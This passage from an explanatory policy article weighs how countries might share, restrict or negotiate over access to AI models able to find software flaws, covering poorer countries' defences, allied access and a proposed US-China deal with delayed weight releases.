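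Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the June order was not necessarily an aberration, even though access returned within weeks, because governments tend to reuse powers once they have tried them. They concede that the danger lies mostly in the future, since most break-ins still exploit basic failings such as missing updates and default passwords.

When they recommended a backup in August, they had Kimi K3 in mind. A country can now download the much stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro. But Washington could restrict allied companies' use of it, and Beijing could withhold the next model. Somebody also still has to run it, and Moonshot recommended at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3.

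### What poorer countries get

Many of the organisations that most need help cannot get that hardware. Costa Rica declared a national emergency in 2022 after criminals attacked its government with ransomware, long before anyone had a model like Mythos. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a country with little money almost certainly gets more protection from basic security than from training a model.

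Martin reports that Chen calls AI an "international public good" and says it should help developing countries close the gap. Free Chinese models give a hospital in Nairobi something that Glasswing doesn't. But criminals who attack the hospital can also use those models for free, and accepting them replaces dependence on Washington with some dependence on Beijing.

### Four ways to use a lead

The American government could restrict the model to domestic users. Having fewer users would reduce the chance that the model leaks, and the country's own systems would get attention first. But American infrastructure also relies on foreign products, including industrial controllers from Germany's Siemens and France's Schneider Electric and telephone network equipment from Sweden's Ericsson. If those companies can't use the model, American utilities have to wait longer for fixes to these products.

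A country that keeps access to itself could also drive allies away. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that the United States long degraded the civilian GPS signal and kept the power to deny it in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China built or revived their own satellite systems, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars.

Sharing with allies would avoid much of this. Woodward and Rogoyski want Washington to publish its criteria for restricting a model, and to preserve access for allied security agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders even when it cuts off everyone else. But each new member makes a leak more likely, as American officials feared when a South Korean telecoms company joined. Sharing only with allies also confirms the Chinese complaint about blocs and leaves out most poorer countries.

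Some would give the tools to defenders everywhere. Companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta argued in a joint statement on 24 July that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Wide access works best for shared software, because a maintainer in Brazil who fixes a Linux flaw also protects an American power company that uses Linux. But it is hard to tell defenders from attackers worldwide, and wide access would also end the lead sooner.

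*Before parity* proposes using the lead to negotiate. Its policy of "restrained advantage and conditional cooperation" includes these steps:

- The United States reaffirms that China must not target civilian infrastructure, and commits itself to the same restraint.
- When a new model passes an agreed level of capability, defenders get time to catch up before its wider use.
- China promises to do the same if its models move ahead.
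- Closer cooperation depends on measurable changes in China's hacking.
- Both governments try to keep the most dangerous models from criminals and other private groups.

In return for Chinese restraint, Anthropic's engineers could use Mythos, up to a set limit, to check the code of selected Chinese companies.

The best argument for a deal is that it addresses the security dilemma directly. *Before parity* warns that the further behind China believes it is, the more reason it has for sabotage. A deal could reduce China's fear of being behind while the United States still has something to offer.

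But the essay also says that China will not negotiate seriously until it has comparable capabilities, as happened with the Soviet Union and nuclear weapons. If so, an agreement would be hardest to reach while the United States is ahead. Neither side could easily check the other's promises, because inspectors can't count secret flaws the way they count missiles. China would also have to show its code to an American company. And if Mythos found a flaw in a Chinese company's product, the company would have to report it to the Chinese government under the two-day rule, even if the faulty code came from an open-source library that American hospitals use.

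Now that Kimi K3.1 Pro exists, it is too late to keep Mythos-level hacking from criminals. The catch-up period looks more achievable, because companies on both sides have voluntarily tried a version of it. Z.ai, for example, held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. If an agreement extended that delay to three months, many software makers could publish their fixes before the weights came out.
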